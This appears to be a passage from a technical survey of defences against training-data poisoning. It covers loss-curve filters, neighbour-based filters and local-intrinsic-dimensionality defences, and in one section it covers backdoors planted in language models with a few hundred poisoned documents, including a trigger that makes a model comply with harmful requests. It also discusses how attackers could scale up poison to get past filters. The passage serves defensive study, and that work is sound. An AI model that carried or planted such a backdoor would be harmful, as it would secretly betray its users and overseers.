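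In *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) measured how many clean images their filter removed from each class. The filter, BaDLoss, removes training images whose loss changes in an unusual way during training. They ran it on a poisoned set of German traffic sign photographs, in 43 classes of very different sizes. It rejected 25.5% of the clean images in the largest tenth of the classes, which average 1,298 images each, and 52.5% in the smallest tenth, which average 140. A typical large class would therefore keep about 967 images and a typical small one about 67, so the ratio between them would rise from about 9:1 to more than 14:1.

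The model's overall accuracy fell only from 97.09% to 94.75%, but that figure gives little weight to rare signs. Alex and colleagues think images from rare classes look abnormal because their loss varies more erratically. They suggest that the defender include every class in the trusted examples BaDLoss uses for comparison. An easy precaution with any of these filters is to list the removed examples by class or patient group before training on the rest.

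### Poison that the model fits well

The poison discussed so far has a high loss under the right model, but backdoored images can have a very low one. They all carry the same trigger and usually the same label, so the network can fit them by learning one simple association. Fitting the clean images is harder, because the network has to learn what cats, ships and lorries look like in thousands of different photographs.

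Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, compared the loss on poisoned and clean images under nine attacks, each of which poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. In all nine, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images during the first few passes through the data. In six, the average loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes. This loss fell faster under stronger attacks. A filter that drops the examples with the highest loss would keep these poisoned images and discard clean ones, increasing the poisoned share. If it dropped 10% of the data, all of it clean, a poisoning rate of 10% would rise to 11.1%.

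This seems to contradict Shen and Sanghavi, whose networks learned clean images before backdoored ones. The amount of poison more likely explains the difference than the type of attack. Li and colleagues point out that earlier work with Shen and Sanghavi's result tested only BadNets, a simple attack that stamps a fixed patch on each image, but BadNets was also among their own nine attacks, and the network learned it quickly. Shen and Sanghavi marked about 250 images out of 50,000, while Li and colleagues marked about 5,000 and report that the loss on the poison falls faster as the poisoning rate goes up. For an attack that blends random noise into the images, Alex and colleagues found that the network learned the poison more easily than clean data at high rates and less easily at low ones. A defender who doesn't know the rate therefore can't tell whether to trim the examples with the highest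 loss or the lowest.

Li and colleagues reversed the rule and treated the examples with the lowest loss as suspects. They did not simply delete these examples, for three reasons. The loss on poisoned images falls quickly only on average, so some of them still have a high loss, and certain attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. After about 20 passes through the data, many clean images have a low loss too. An example's loss reveals that it is poisoned only after the network has learned the backdoor.

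Their method, anti-backdoor learning, has two stages. In the first, the network minimises

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot\ell$$

for each example, where ℓ is the example's loss and γ is a threshold, set at 0.5. Above the threshold this is ordinary training. Below it the sign changes, so training pushes the loss back up. Clean examples tend to stay near 0.5, while the loss on backdoored examples falls so fast that they escape below it. The defender then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. In the second stage, training continues normally on the other 99% but raises the loss on the 1%, which breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's label.

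At a poisoning rate of 10%, at least nine-tenths of the poison stays in the training data throughout. Li and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the poisoned images share one trigger and one label, so unlearning the link between trigger and label on a few images removes it for the rest. They report that unlearning 1% of the training data was enough even when half the data was poisoned.

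### Comparing whole loss curves

Alex and colleagues found that neither high nor low loss identifies backdoors in general. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, images with a single altered pixel kept a higher loss than clean ones throughout training. Images from the Narcissus attack, which uses a computer-optimised trigger, had a higher loss than clean ones until the tenth pass and a lower one afterwards. A filter that uses the loss from only one moment in training could miss either attack.

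BaDLoss therefore compares the whole curve. It requires 250 examples that the defender knows to be clean, and works as follows:

1. Train a network on all the data for 30% of the usual number of passes, and record every example's loss after each pass.
2. Treat each example's list of losses as a point in space, and find the 50 trusted examples whose lists are closest to it.
3. Score the example by its average distance from those 50.
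4. Remove the 40% of examples with the highest scores, and train a new network on the rest.

The record of losses takes up only 72 MB for ImageNet, with 15 passes over 1.2 million images. The extra training is a larger overhead.

The main tests combined several attacks in one data set, since more than one attacker may poison data collected from the internet. In CIFAR-10, there were seven attacks with 25 to 1,500 images each, and the poisoning rate was about 8%. An attack that fails alone can succeed when combined with others. On the traffic signs, the single-pixel trigger worked 1% of the time by itself and 93% of the time alongside the other attacks.

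The table gives the accuracy on clean images, followed by the average attack success rate. For the middle column, Alex and colleagues used a simple form of the reversed rule, removing the 15% of examples with the lowest loss and retraining.

| Data set | No defence | Lowest-loss 15% removed | BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.76% / 81.12% | 90.73% / 63.87% | 88.43% / 7.98% |
| Traffic signs | 97.09% / 89.24% | 97.13% / 86.20% | 94.75% / 10.29% |
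| Imagenette | 90.85% / 72.81% | 88.08% / 32.77% | 85.58% / 19.17% |

Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet with about 9,500 training images, and Alex and colleagues suspect that loss curves are too noisy in a set that small. On the full ImageNet, BaDLoss reduced the average success rate from 88.57% to 15.61% and the accuracy from 57.99% to 54.49%.

The paper labels the middle column "Anti-Backdoor Learning", which is unfair to the original method because Alex and colleagues found its unlearning stage unstable and replaced it with plain removal. Li and colleagues had already rejected removal as ineffective. The column still shows how removal fails. On CIFAR-10, removal cut the success rate of Narcissus from 99.93% to 4.99% and another attack's from 99.98% to 14.92%, but it stopped none of the other five. The attacks that the network learns most thoroughly can fill the low end of the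 ranking, so that removal misses the others.

BaDLoss works only if the defender removes far more than the poisoned share. Alex and colleagues varied the amount removed on CIFAR-10, in runs separate from those above:

| Share of training data removed | Accuracy on clean images | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91.59% | 82.15% |
| 10% | 91.33% | 82.24% |
| 20% | 90.95% | 60.24% |
| 30% | 89.88% | 33.25% |
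| 40% | 88.43% | 11.35% |
| 50% | 85.75% | 6.39% |
| 60% | 81.69% | 7.25% |

A defender who knew that 8% of the data was poisoned and removed 10% to be safe would have gained nothing. Removing 40% of the data protects against most of the attacks, but not all. At that level the filter removes 20,000 images, of which only about 4,000 can be poisoned, so it discards at least 16,000 clean images, more than a third of the clean data.

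The results are also weaker when there is only one attack. On CIFAR-10, BaDLoss held single attacks to an average success rate of 4.02%, but accuracy fell from 91.89% to 85.05%. On the traffic signs, single attacks succeeded 32.70% of the time, compared with 9.72% under an older defence that reconstructs the trigger from the trained network. Alex and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could choose the trigger or the amount of poison so that the loss curves match those of clean images. They expect this to take a lot of resources and did not try it.

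### When the poison is a few hundred documents

All the experiments on photographs poisoned at least a few images in every ten thousand. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in language models with a far smaller share of poisoned data. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents spread at random through the training text. Each model saw about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

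Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears, and then produces gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity increased by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 in models of every size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

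The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If a defender of the larger model trims the 1% of its 260 billion tokens with the highest loss, the trim removes about 6,200 tokens for every poisoned one, even if it catches all the poison. That may be acceptable with so much text, provided the lost 1% isn't mostly a rare language or a specialist subject. If the poison has an ordinary loss, the same trim removes two or three of the 250 documents and leaves the attack intact.

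iTrim estimates the poisoning rate from a kink in the loss, which would not work when so few tokens are poisoned. Even if every poisoned token had a loss 10 units above the average, removing them all would change the average by only 0.000016.

A filter that catches most of the poison may not be enough either. It has to remove 60% of 250 poisoned documents to leave 100, the number with which the attack failed. But an attacker who expects a filter to catch 90% can submit 2,500 documents so that 250 get through, and all 2,500 make up only 0.0016% of the text.

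Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, a stage that uses much smaller data sets. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. A defender therefore can't count on dilution at either stage. The threat may be more limited than these results suggest, though. The backdoors were simple, and further training on clean text slowly weakened one that switches the model from English to German. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives realistic safety training later.

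### Loss filters on language-model data

Souly and colleagues did not test a filter. Their gibberish poison would probably be easy to find, because no model can learn to predict tokens drawn at random. *Winter Soldier* (2025) reports a similar weakness in poison designed to plant a hidden response during pretraining. The attack was not designed to be stealthy, and a standard text-quality classifier marked all the crafted documents as low quality, so a developer could have removed them before training.

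Fluent poison is harder to catch. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), the attacker adds biased answers to the examples used to teach a model to follow instructions. Measured with a separate model, Gemma2-27B, these answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for the harmless ones, so a filter that removes the least predictable text would keep the biased answers and discard harmless ones. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) also found a lower average perplexity in poisoned examples than in clean ones.

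Perplexity under a separate model measures only how ordinary a text looks. TRIM and ITLM use the loss under the model being trained, which also reflects what that model has learned from the poison. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tested both measures on backdoored fine-tuning data for three tasks, with poisoning rates of 2% to 10%. A filter that ranked inputs by perplexity and was allowed to flag up to 5% of the clean examples found 2.8% of the poison in multiple-choice questions and none in the other two tasks.

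Ranking by training loss did even worse. Wu and colleagues measured the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned answer had a higher loss than a randomly chosen clean one after two passes of fine-tuning. Random ranking would score 0.5. The scores were 0.029 for multiple-choice questions and 0.000 for both classifying the sentiment of tweets and open-ended questions. In the last two tasks, practically every poisoned answer had a lower loss than practically every clean one.

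Wu and colleagues suggest filtering in the opposite direction may help. On their data this would separate the poison almost perfectly, since reversing the ranking turns a score of 0.000 into 1.000. But they did not build such a filter, and their lowest poisoning rate was more than 10,000 times the share of poison in the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest models. A filter that removed only the lowest-loss text would also miss the random-token poison, whose loss stays high.

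## Measuring how unusual a point's neighbourhood is

When a network fits poisoned examples as well as clean ones, a filter can't use loss to tell them apart. One alternative is to use each example's position relative to the others.

### Distance to the class centre

The simplest check averages the features of each class to find its centre (the centroid) and drops the examples furthest from it. This works best when the class forms one compact, roughly round group and the poison lies outside it. The slab filter, a variant, projects the examples onto the line between two class centres and drops those at unusual positions along it, so it ignores displacement at right angles to that line.

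The average also includes the poisoned examples. If a class has 50 clean examples with an average of 0 and an attacker adds five at 10, the average moves to (5 × 10)/55 ≈ 0.91.

Filtering by distance from the centre is harder when there are many features. If 100 independent features each have a standard deviation of 1, a typical clean example is about √100 = 10 from the centre. An attacker can therefore place a poisoned example ten standard deviations out in the most damaging direction, keep it average in every other respect, and have it be no further from the centre than a typical clean one. Ding, Yang and Huang (2021), in *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks*, cite earlier work which found that high dimensionality gives attackers more room to evade both the centre and slab filters.

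### Distance to neighbours, and their labels

A nearest-neighbour filter measures the distance from each example to its kth nearest neighbour and drops the examples with the largest distances. It doesn't assume that classes have a particular shape, but it does assume that poisoned examples are isolated. An attacker can evade it by submitting enough near-copies of one point that each copy has plenty of close neighbours. The filter also applies the same threshold everywhere, although clean examples are further apart in some regions than in others. The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing the density around a point with the density around its neighbours.

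*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses the neighbours' labels instead. Its filter represents each image by the values in the network's next-to-last layer, finds the image's nearest neighbours there, and drops the image if its label isn't the most common one among them.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 against two clean-label attacks. Feature collision, described earlier with the speed-limit sign, makes the network represent each poisoned image almost identically to one chosen target. The convex polytope attack places several poisoned images around the target. In either attack, an image labelled "frog" might end up surrounded by aeroplanes, and it can be detected because its label differs from theirs.

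| Attack | Filter | Poison removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Feature collision | Class centre | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% |
| Convex polytope | Deep k-NN | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% |
| Convex polytope | Class centre | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99% |

Both tests favoured the defender. The network that produced the representations had learned only from clean images, and the poison was in the fine-tuning data. The attacks predate the filter, so nobody had designed them to evade it. Peri and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may work less well if the poison doesn't gather near the target, and they offer it as a baseline for stronger attacks to beat.

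The number of neighbours has to be more than twice the number of poisoned images, or the poisoned images can outnumber the clean ones around them. Peri and colleagues recommend one to two times the size of the largest class. Beyond that, the neighbourhood includes so many images from other classes that the filter discards clean images. The filter also began to fail when the target's class had less than about 70% as many images as the others, because there were too few correctly labelled neighbours to outnumber the poisoned ones. Duplicating the smaller class's images until the classes were equal in size fixed this.

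### Outlying gradients

SEVER, an algorithm from 2018, searches for outliers among the gradients instead of the features. The gradient of an example's loss gives the strength and direction of that example's pull on the model's parameters. SEVER fits the model to all the data, computes every example's gradient and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It then drops the examples whose gradients are most extreme along that direction, refits, and repeats. This assumes that clean gradients don't vary enormously in any single direction, so poison strong enough to move the model will stand out.

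This can catch poison that a trimmed loss misses. In the earlier example with clean points (1,1) to (4,4) and a poisoned point at (40,0), trimming kept the poisoned point because its residual, 0.74, was the smallest of the five. The gradient of the squared error is 2x(θx − y), so the residual is multiplied by the feature. The poisoned point's gradient is therefore 58.9, while the largest clean one, at (4,4), is 31.4 in the opposite direction. Dropping the point with the largest gradient gives the correct θ = 1.

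As with trimming, the defender has to decide how many examples to drop, and those dropped may include a small group of genuine but unusual patients.

### Density and the number of dimensions

DBSCAN, a clustering method, takes a radius and a minimum count. A point is a core point if more than that number of points lie within the radius. Core points within the radius of each other join the same cluster, along with any other points within the radius of a core point. The remaining points are outliers. Ding and colleagues run DBSCAN on each class separately, keep the largest cluster and drop all other points. This also removes any dense group of poisoned copies that is separate from the clean data.

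They prove that the largest cluster is exactly the clean data under certain conditions. Every poisoned point must be at least some distance δ from the region where clean data occurs, the edge of that region must be smooth, and there must be enough clean points to fill it without gaps. If Δ is the width of the region, the number of points needed grows at least as fast as

$$\left(\frac{\Delta}{\delta}\right)^{\rho}$$

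The exponent ρ is the doubling dimension of the region, which means that 2^ρ balls of half the radius are enough to cover any ball in the region. When the region is ten times as wide as the gap δ, this expression is 100 for ρ = 2 and a million for ρ = 6.

Ding and colleagues tested the method with support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible gap. On a data set of 8,124 mushrooms, they measured each filter by its F1 score, which is 1 if the filter removes all the poison and nothing else. With α between 4% and 10%, DBSCAN scored 0.72 to 0.87. The class-centre filter scored 0.34 to 0.40 against label flipping and 0.65 to 0.69 against an optimised attack. The slab filter scored at most 0.30, and the nearest-neighbour filter at most 0.17. But knowing the amount of poison helped DBSCAN, because Ding and colleagues adjusted its radius until the number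 of points outside the largest cluster matched the number of poisoned points. Under that rule, a score of 0.72 means that about 28% of the poison stayed in.

In tests on synthetic data, making the surface that contains the data more complicated reduced most defences' accuracy far more than adding features did. Data with thousands of features may lie on a surface with few dimensions. Photographs of one object on a turntable, for example, differ only in the angle, so they lie along a curve.

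### From the volume of a ball to LID

Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a solid ball multiplies its volume by 8. In d dimensions the factor is 2^d. The dimension can therefore be worked out from two radii and two volumes:

$$\frac{V_2}{V_1}=\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)^{d}\quad\Rightarrow\quad d=\frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}$$

For data, we count the points within each radius instead of measuring volume. If 10 points lie within distance 1 of an example and 40 lie within distance 2, then d = ln 4/ln 2 = 2, so the data around that example spreads out like a flat sheet.

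Michael Houle turned this into a definition that doesn't depend on the choice of two radii. Let F(r) be the probability that a randomly drawn point lies within distance r of the example. Comparing the radius r with the slightly larger radius (1+ε)r, and letting ε shrink to zero, gives

$$\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\frac{\ln\big(F((1+\varepsilon)r)/F(r)\big)}{\ln(1+\varepsilon)}=\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

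Here F′(r) is the rate at which F grows. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of the example is the value this expression approaches as r goes to zero. If points fill a d-dimensional surface evenly, F(r) is proportional to r^d and the expression equals d at every radius. Real data is less regular, so LID is usually not a whole number.

A defender has a finite list of points instead of F, and has to estimate LID from the distances r₁, …, r_k to the k nearest neighbours. Let r_max be the largest of these. If F grows like r^d out to that distance, the log-likelihood of the observed distances is

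$$k\ln d+(d-1)\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_{max}}-k\ln r_{max}$$

Setting its derivative with respect to d to zero gives the maximum-likelihood estimate:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_{max}}\right)^{-1}$$

The furthest neighbour always contributes ln 1 = 0. Some versions therefore divide by k − 1 instead of k. At k = 5, this lowers every estimate by a fifth and leaves the ranking unchanged.

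### Three neighbourhoods

The table works through three examples with k = 5.

| Position of the point | Distances to its neighbours | Mean of ln(r_i/r_max) | Estimated LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among ordinary data | 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | −0.276 | 3.63 |
| Isolated | 4.0, 4.2, 4.3, 4.4, 4.5 | −0.051 | 19.6 |
| In a tight group far from the rest | 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 4.0, 4.2 | −3.495 | 0.29 |

The isolated point scores high because its neighbours are all at nearly the same distance from it. A ball around it is empty up to a radius of 4.0 and contains all five neighbours by 4.5. Such sudden growth in the number of points would normally require many dimensions. The score depends only on the ratios of the distances, so multiplying them all by ten would leave it at 19.6.

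The ball around the point in the tight group contains three neighbours at a radius of 0.02, but the radius must grow 200-fold to reach a fourth. The number of neighbours grows so slowly with the radius that the dimension is below 1.

Isolated poison therefore has a high LID, while clustered poison has a low one. A filter that drops only points with high scores removes the isolated point and keeps the cluster. Dropping points at both extremes would catch both kinds in this example, but it would also remove more clean data. An attacker who knows the rule could also place poison so that its LID falls between the extremes.

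### What the theory supports

Some of the theory concerns how easily an attacker can change which points are neighbours. Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, show that the noise needed to turn a more distant neighbour into the nearest one shrinks, on average, as LID rises. They extended the analysis in *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (2020). *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020) refines it with an exact formula for the distribution of the size of the change needed.

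The ball-growth rule shows why. If F grows like r^d, the 100th neighbour is 100^(1/d) times as far away as the first. At d = 2 it is ten times as far, so the attacker has to remove 90% of the distance to make the 100th neighbour the nearest. At d = 20 it is only 1.26 times as far, so removing 21% is enough. A high LID therefore identifies clean regions where small changes have a large effect, but it doesn't imply that a point is poisoned.

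Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, address the question that matters for a filter, which is how moving a point changes its own LID. An attacker moves a clean point a to a new position b, while a second clean point c stays put. Let s be the distance from b back to a, and y the distance from b to c, with s smaller than y. For a large enough data set and a small positive margin η, they prove that

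$$\frac{\ln\big(F_b(y)/F_b(s)\big)}{\ln(y/s+\eta)}\le \mathrm{LID}(b)\le\frac{\ln\big(F_b(y)/F_b(s)\big)}{\ln(y/s-\eta)}$$

where F_b is the distribution of distances from b. Apart from η, this is the ball-growth formula with s and y as the two radii. When the attacker moves b far from everything, a and c end up at similar distances from it, so y/s approaches 1 and the denominators become small. Going from y/s = 2 to y/s = 1.1 makes the logarithm about seven times smaller. Weerasinghe and colleagues conclude that larger moves produce a higher LID. But the numerator can shrink as well, since fewer points may lie between the two distances, so the bound alone doesn't prove it.

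Their experiments showed the pattern in 50 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, which they moved in the direction that most increased a model's error. The estimated LID and both bounds rose with the size of the move. Only 5.56% of the moves on MNIST, and 0.65% on CIFAR-10, brought the image closer to the reference point. However, the moves went up to 2.5 times the original distance between the image and that point, and real attackers tend to make smaller ones to avoid detection. These results are evidence about single points pushed away from the data, like the isolated point in the table, not about poison placed in groups.

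LID has a longer history as a general outlier score. Von Brünken, Houle and Zimek (2015), in *Intrinsic Dimensional Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, used it to evaluate local outliers, and Houle, Schubert and Zimek (2018) presented a detector that uses intrinsic dimensionality as the outlier score. The public data-mining library ELKI implements that detector in its class *LID*. Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, cite the 2018 work as evidence that outliers tend to have a high LID in practice.

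A high LID score can also mean that a clean example comes from a complicated part of the data. The method of Anderberg and colleagues therefore uses LID as a correction instead of a score. It divides the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour by the same distance for each of its neighbours, raises each ratio to the power of that neighbour's LID, and averages the results. A ratio of 1.2 becomes 1.44 if the neighbour's LID is 2, which is hardly suspicious, but about 38 if the LID is 20. A simplified form of LOF leaves out the exponent, which is the same as assuming that the LID is 1 everywhere.

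On 393 real data sets, this method ranked outliers better on average than LOF, simplified LOF or nearest-neighbour distance. Its advantage was largest on data sets where LID varied widely. Anderberg and colleagues used the true outlier labels to choose the best number of neighbours for each method and data set, and a defender doesn't have those labels. The outliers also weren't created by an attacker. N-LID, a score designed for poisoned data, also compares a point's LID with that of its neighbours.

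### Choosing k

If the power law behind the LID estimate holds, the estimate's standard error is about LID/√k, which is 45% of the LID at k = 5 and 10% at k = 100. A larger k gives a steadier estimate but includes more distant points, where the data may no longer resemble the point's immediate surroundings. Anderberg and colleagues tried values of k from 5 to 780. They prefer the maximum-likelihood estimate to one that also uses the distances between the neighbours, because an outlier's neighbours may all be ordinary points and make the outlier look ordinary too.

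Whether the estimate reveals clustered poison can depend on k. In the third neighbourhood above, k = 3 includes only the other members of the group, at distances of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, and the estimate is 2.2, which looks normal. At k = 5 it falls to 0.29. At k = 100, with the other 97 neighbours spread evenly between 4.0 and 4.5, it rises to about 4.3 and looks normal again, because the few very close neighbours and the many distant ones offset each other. A defender who doesn't know how large a group to expect should compute the estimate for several values of k.

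### Features, labels and scale

The distances can come from the raw inputs, from a network layer or from a kernel. Distances between raw pixels don't reveal a feature-collision attack. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) uses the LID values at each layer of a network to detect manipulated inputs. But a network trained on poisoned data may have learned to represent the poison as ordinary, so a network trained on trusted data is safer.

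A kernel K measures the similarity of two examples and defines a squared distance between them of K(a,a) + K(b,b) − 2K(a,b). K-LID, a defence for SVMs, uses this kind of distance. With the common Gaussian kernel, exp(−γr²), the distance never exceeds √2, so all remote points look about equally far away. Setting γ = 1 raises the score of the ordinary point in the table from 3.6 to 5.1, and that of the isolated point from 19.6 to about 70 million. The ranking doesn't change, but an average or a threshold computed from such scores could be useless.

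A defender cannot detect a flipped label from distances between features alone, because a photograph of a cat has the same neighbours whether its label is "cat" or "dog". The defender can instead measure LID only among examples with the same label. In regression, the defender can add the response as another coordinate, but it may have little effect on the distance when there are many features. Suppose all values run from 0 to 1 and neighbours typically differ by 0.3 in each feature. Moving a response across its whole range raises the distance from 0.42 to 1.09 with two features, but only from 3.88 to 4.00 with 167, the number in the Warfarin data. The defender can multiply the response by a larger factor to increase its effect, but must then choose that factor.

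Scaling all the features equally has no effect on LID, but scaling only one of them does. For example, if a table records weight in grams and age in years, weight accounts for nearly all of the distance between points, so the data looks one-dimensional.

### Duplicates, batches and cost

An exact duplicate is at distance zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the LID estimate is either zero or an error, depending on the software. Replacing the zero distance with a tiny number avoids the error, but that arbitrary number largely determines the score. Anderberg and colleagues removed all duplicates first. For a defender, removal can destroy evidence, because an attacker may have submitted the same record many times and the one remaining copy may look isolated. It is better to count the copies before removing them. The copying that helps deep k-NN with small classes also creates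 zero distances for LID.

Most of the computation goes into finding the neighbours. Comparing every pair among 50,000 images requires 1.25 billion distances. Splitting the images into random batches of 1,000 and searching only within each batch reduces this to about 25 million. However, the five nearest images in a batch correspond roughly to the 250 nearest in the full data, so the score describes a much larger neighbourhood.

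Batches can also reverse the signal. A point with three close companions has about a 94% chance of landing in a batch with none of them. It then looks isolated and scores high instead of low. A threshold chosen for one batch size may therefore fail for another.

Reducing the number of features also saves time. Houle and Kawarabayashi show in *The Effect of Random Projection on Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that randomly projecting data onto fewer dimensions changes LID little if the number of remaining dimensions is much larger than the LID. Images with thousands of pixels but an LID of around 20 might be safe to compress to a few hundred dimensions before estimating LID.

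## Defences built on local intrinsic dimensionality

A LID estimate gives the defender one number for each training example. The defender must then decide which scores are suspicious, and whether to delete those examples or only reduce their influence on the model. Researchers at the University of Melbourne published four such defences between 2020 and 2022.

| Defence | Model it protects | Score | Treatment of suspects | What the defender must supply |
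|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-LID | Support vector machine | LID within the example's class, divided by LID relative to the other class | Lower weight | Typical scores of clean and poisoned examples |
| N-LID | Linear regression | Neighbours' average LID, divided by the example's own | Lower weight | Typical scores in one version, nothing in the other |
| BIG-LID | Nonlinear regression | LID of the most influential examples | Lower weight | A validation set |
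| COLLIDER | Deep network | Loss gradient and LID | Deletion | The share of the data to keep |

### K-LID

An SVM pays a penalty for each training example that lies on the wrong side of its margin. Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, multiply each penalty by a weight β:

$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i\beta_i\,\xi_i$$

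Here ξ_i measures how far example i is on the wrong side, w and b define the boundary, and C sets the overall penalty for such errors. The same error adds a tenth as much to the penalty for an example with a weight of 0.1 as for one with a weight of 1.

Ordinary LID can't reveal a flipped label, so the K-LID score uses the labels. It divides an example's LID among examples with the same label by its LID among examples with the other label. A mislabelled example is surrounded by examples with the other label, which should make this ratio unusual.

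The distances come from the Gaussian kernel K, but K-LID doesn't use the bounded kernel distance described earlier. It uses

$$t=\frac{1}{K}-1=e^{\gamma r^2}-1$$

where r is the ordinary distance. This t grows without limit, and the choice of γ can reverse the ranking of two points. The ordinary and isolated points in the previous section had LIDs of 3.63 and 19.6. With a very small γ, using t halves both scores, so the isolated point still has the higher one. With γ = 1, the ordinary point scores 1.3 and the isolated point 0.5.

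The defence works as follows:

1. Collect scores for examples known to be clean and for examples known to be poisoned.
2. Try many values of γ, and keep the one that makes the two sets of scores most different.
3. For each class and each possible score, divide how common the score is among clean examples by how common it is among poisoned ones.
4. Cap the largest of these likelihood ratios, rescale them to run from 0.1 to 1, and fit a smooth curve to them.
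5. Read each training example's weight off the curve and train the SVM.

Because the weights come from the observed scores, the defender doesn't have to assume in advance whether poisoned examples score high or low. But the defender does need some poisoned examples, which Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest obtaining by simulating an attack or asking an expert to check part of the data. Their experiments instead used the scores of the examples that the attack had actually changed, so the results measure how well K-LID works when the defender already knows how poisoned examples score.

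Tests of the defence used five public data sets and a simulated radio network, with 364 to 1,500 training examples each. The table gives the percentage of test examples that each SVM misclassified, averaged over attack rates from 0 to 30%. The label attack, alfa-tilt, flips labels to tilt the decision boundary as far as possible. The feature attack moves examples in the direction that most increases the error. LS-SVM is an older SVM variant that spreads influence across all the examples and needs no information about the poison.

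| Data set | Flipped labels: no defence | K-LID | LS-SVM | Altered features: no defence | K-LID | LS-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.13 | 6.64 | 16.76 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Acoustic | 43.87 | 40.72 | 43.78 | 29.61 | 28.12 | 28.78 |
| Ijcnn1 | 32.60 | 27.05 | 26.00 | 16.42 | 15.51 | 12.07 |
| Seismic | 33.93 | 30.26 | 31.90 | 22.52 | 21.23 | 22.11 |
| Splice | 30.47 | 26.64 | 30.58 | 20.94 | 18.65 | 19.16 |
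| Radio network | 42.79 | 37.68 | 22.81 | 30.38 | 29.47 | 28.29 |

K-LID had a lower error than the undefended SVM in all 30 combinations of data set and label attack, by 3.8 percentage points on average. Against attacks that alter features, its error was lower in 16 of 18 combinations, and the average gain was 1.9 points. These gains are modest for a defence that is given the poisoned points' scores. LS-SVM did better than K-LID in 15 of the 48 combinations, and the difference was almost 15 points against alfa-tilt on the radio data.

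K-LID worked less well when the attacker flipped 30% of the labels. Weerasinghe and colleagues think that with so many labels flipped, the flipped examples become each other's same-label neighbours, so their scores look normal. The clean and poisoned scores then overlap, and most examples get the same low weight. The same thing can happen when the scores use ordinary distances instead of kernel distances, and on the Acoustic data that version could do worse than no defence. Weerasinghe and colleagues estimated the scores within random batches of 100 examples, using 10 to 99 neighbours. With 99 neighbours, the neighbourhood includes every other example in the batch, so the score is hardly local.

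### N-LID

N-LID is the rival method that Weerasinghe and colleagues were testing when they found the row-order problem in TRIM's code. For an example x with nearest neighbours x₁, …, x_k, the score is

$$\text{N-LID}(x)=\frac{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x_i)}{\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)}$$

A point in a uniform region has an N-LID of about 1. In the paper's illustration, a poisoned point has an N-LID of 2.89, so its neighbours' average LID is nearly three times its own. Weerasinghe and colleagues report that poisoned examples generally had higher N-LIDs than clean ones, and they give less weight to examples with high values.

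In one version, the defender must know how N-LID is distributed among both clean and poisoned examples. It then computes weights from a likelihood ratio, as K-LID does. The other version assumes only that a high N-LID is suspicious. It rescales the scores to a value v between 0 and 1, and turns v into a weight with one of three curves. (The paper prints the linear curve as 1/v, which would give weights above 1. It must be a misprint for 1 − v.)

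| Scaled score v | Convex: 1 − √(2v − v²) | Linear: 1 − v | Concave: 1 − v² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The convex curve suppresses all but the least suspicious examples, while the concave curve suppresses only the most suspicious. The convex curve had the lower average error on four of the five data sets, including house prices, where it was 58% lower, and loans, where it was 9% lower. Weerasinghe and colleagues attribute this to the repetition in linear regression data.

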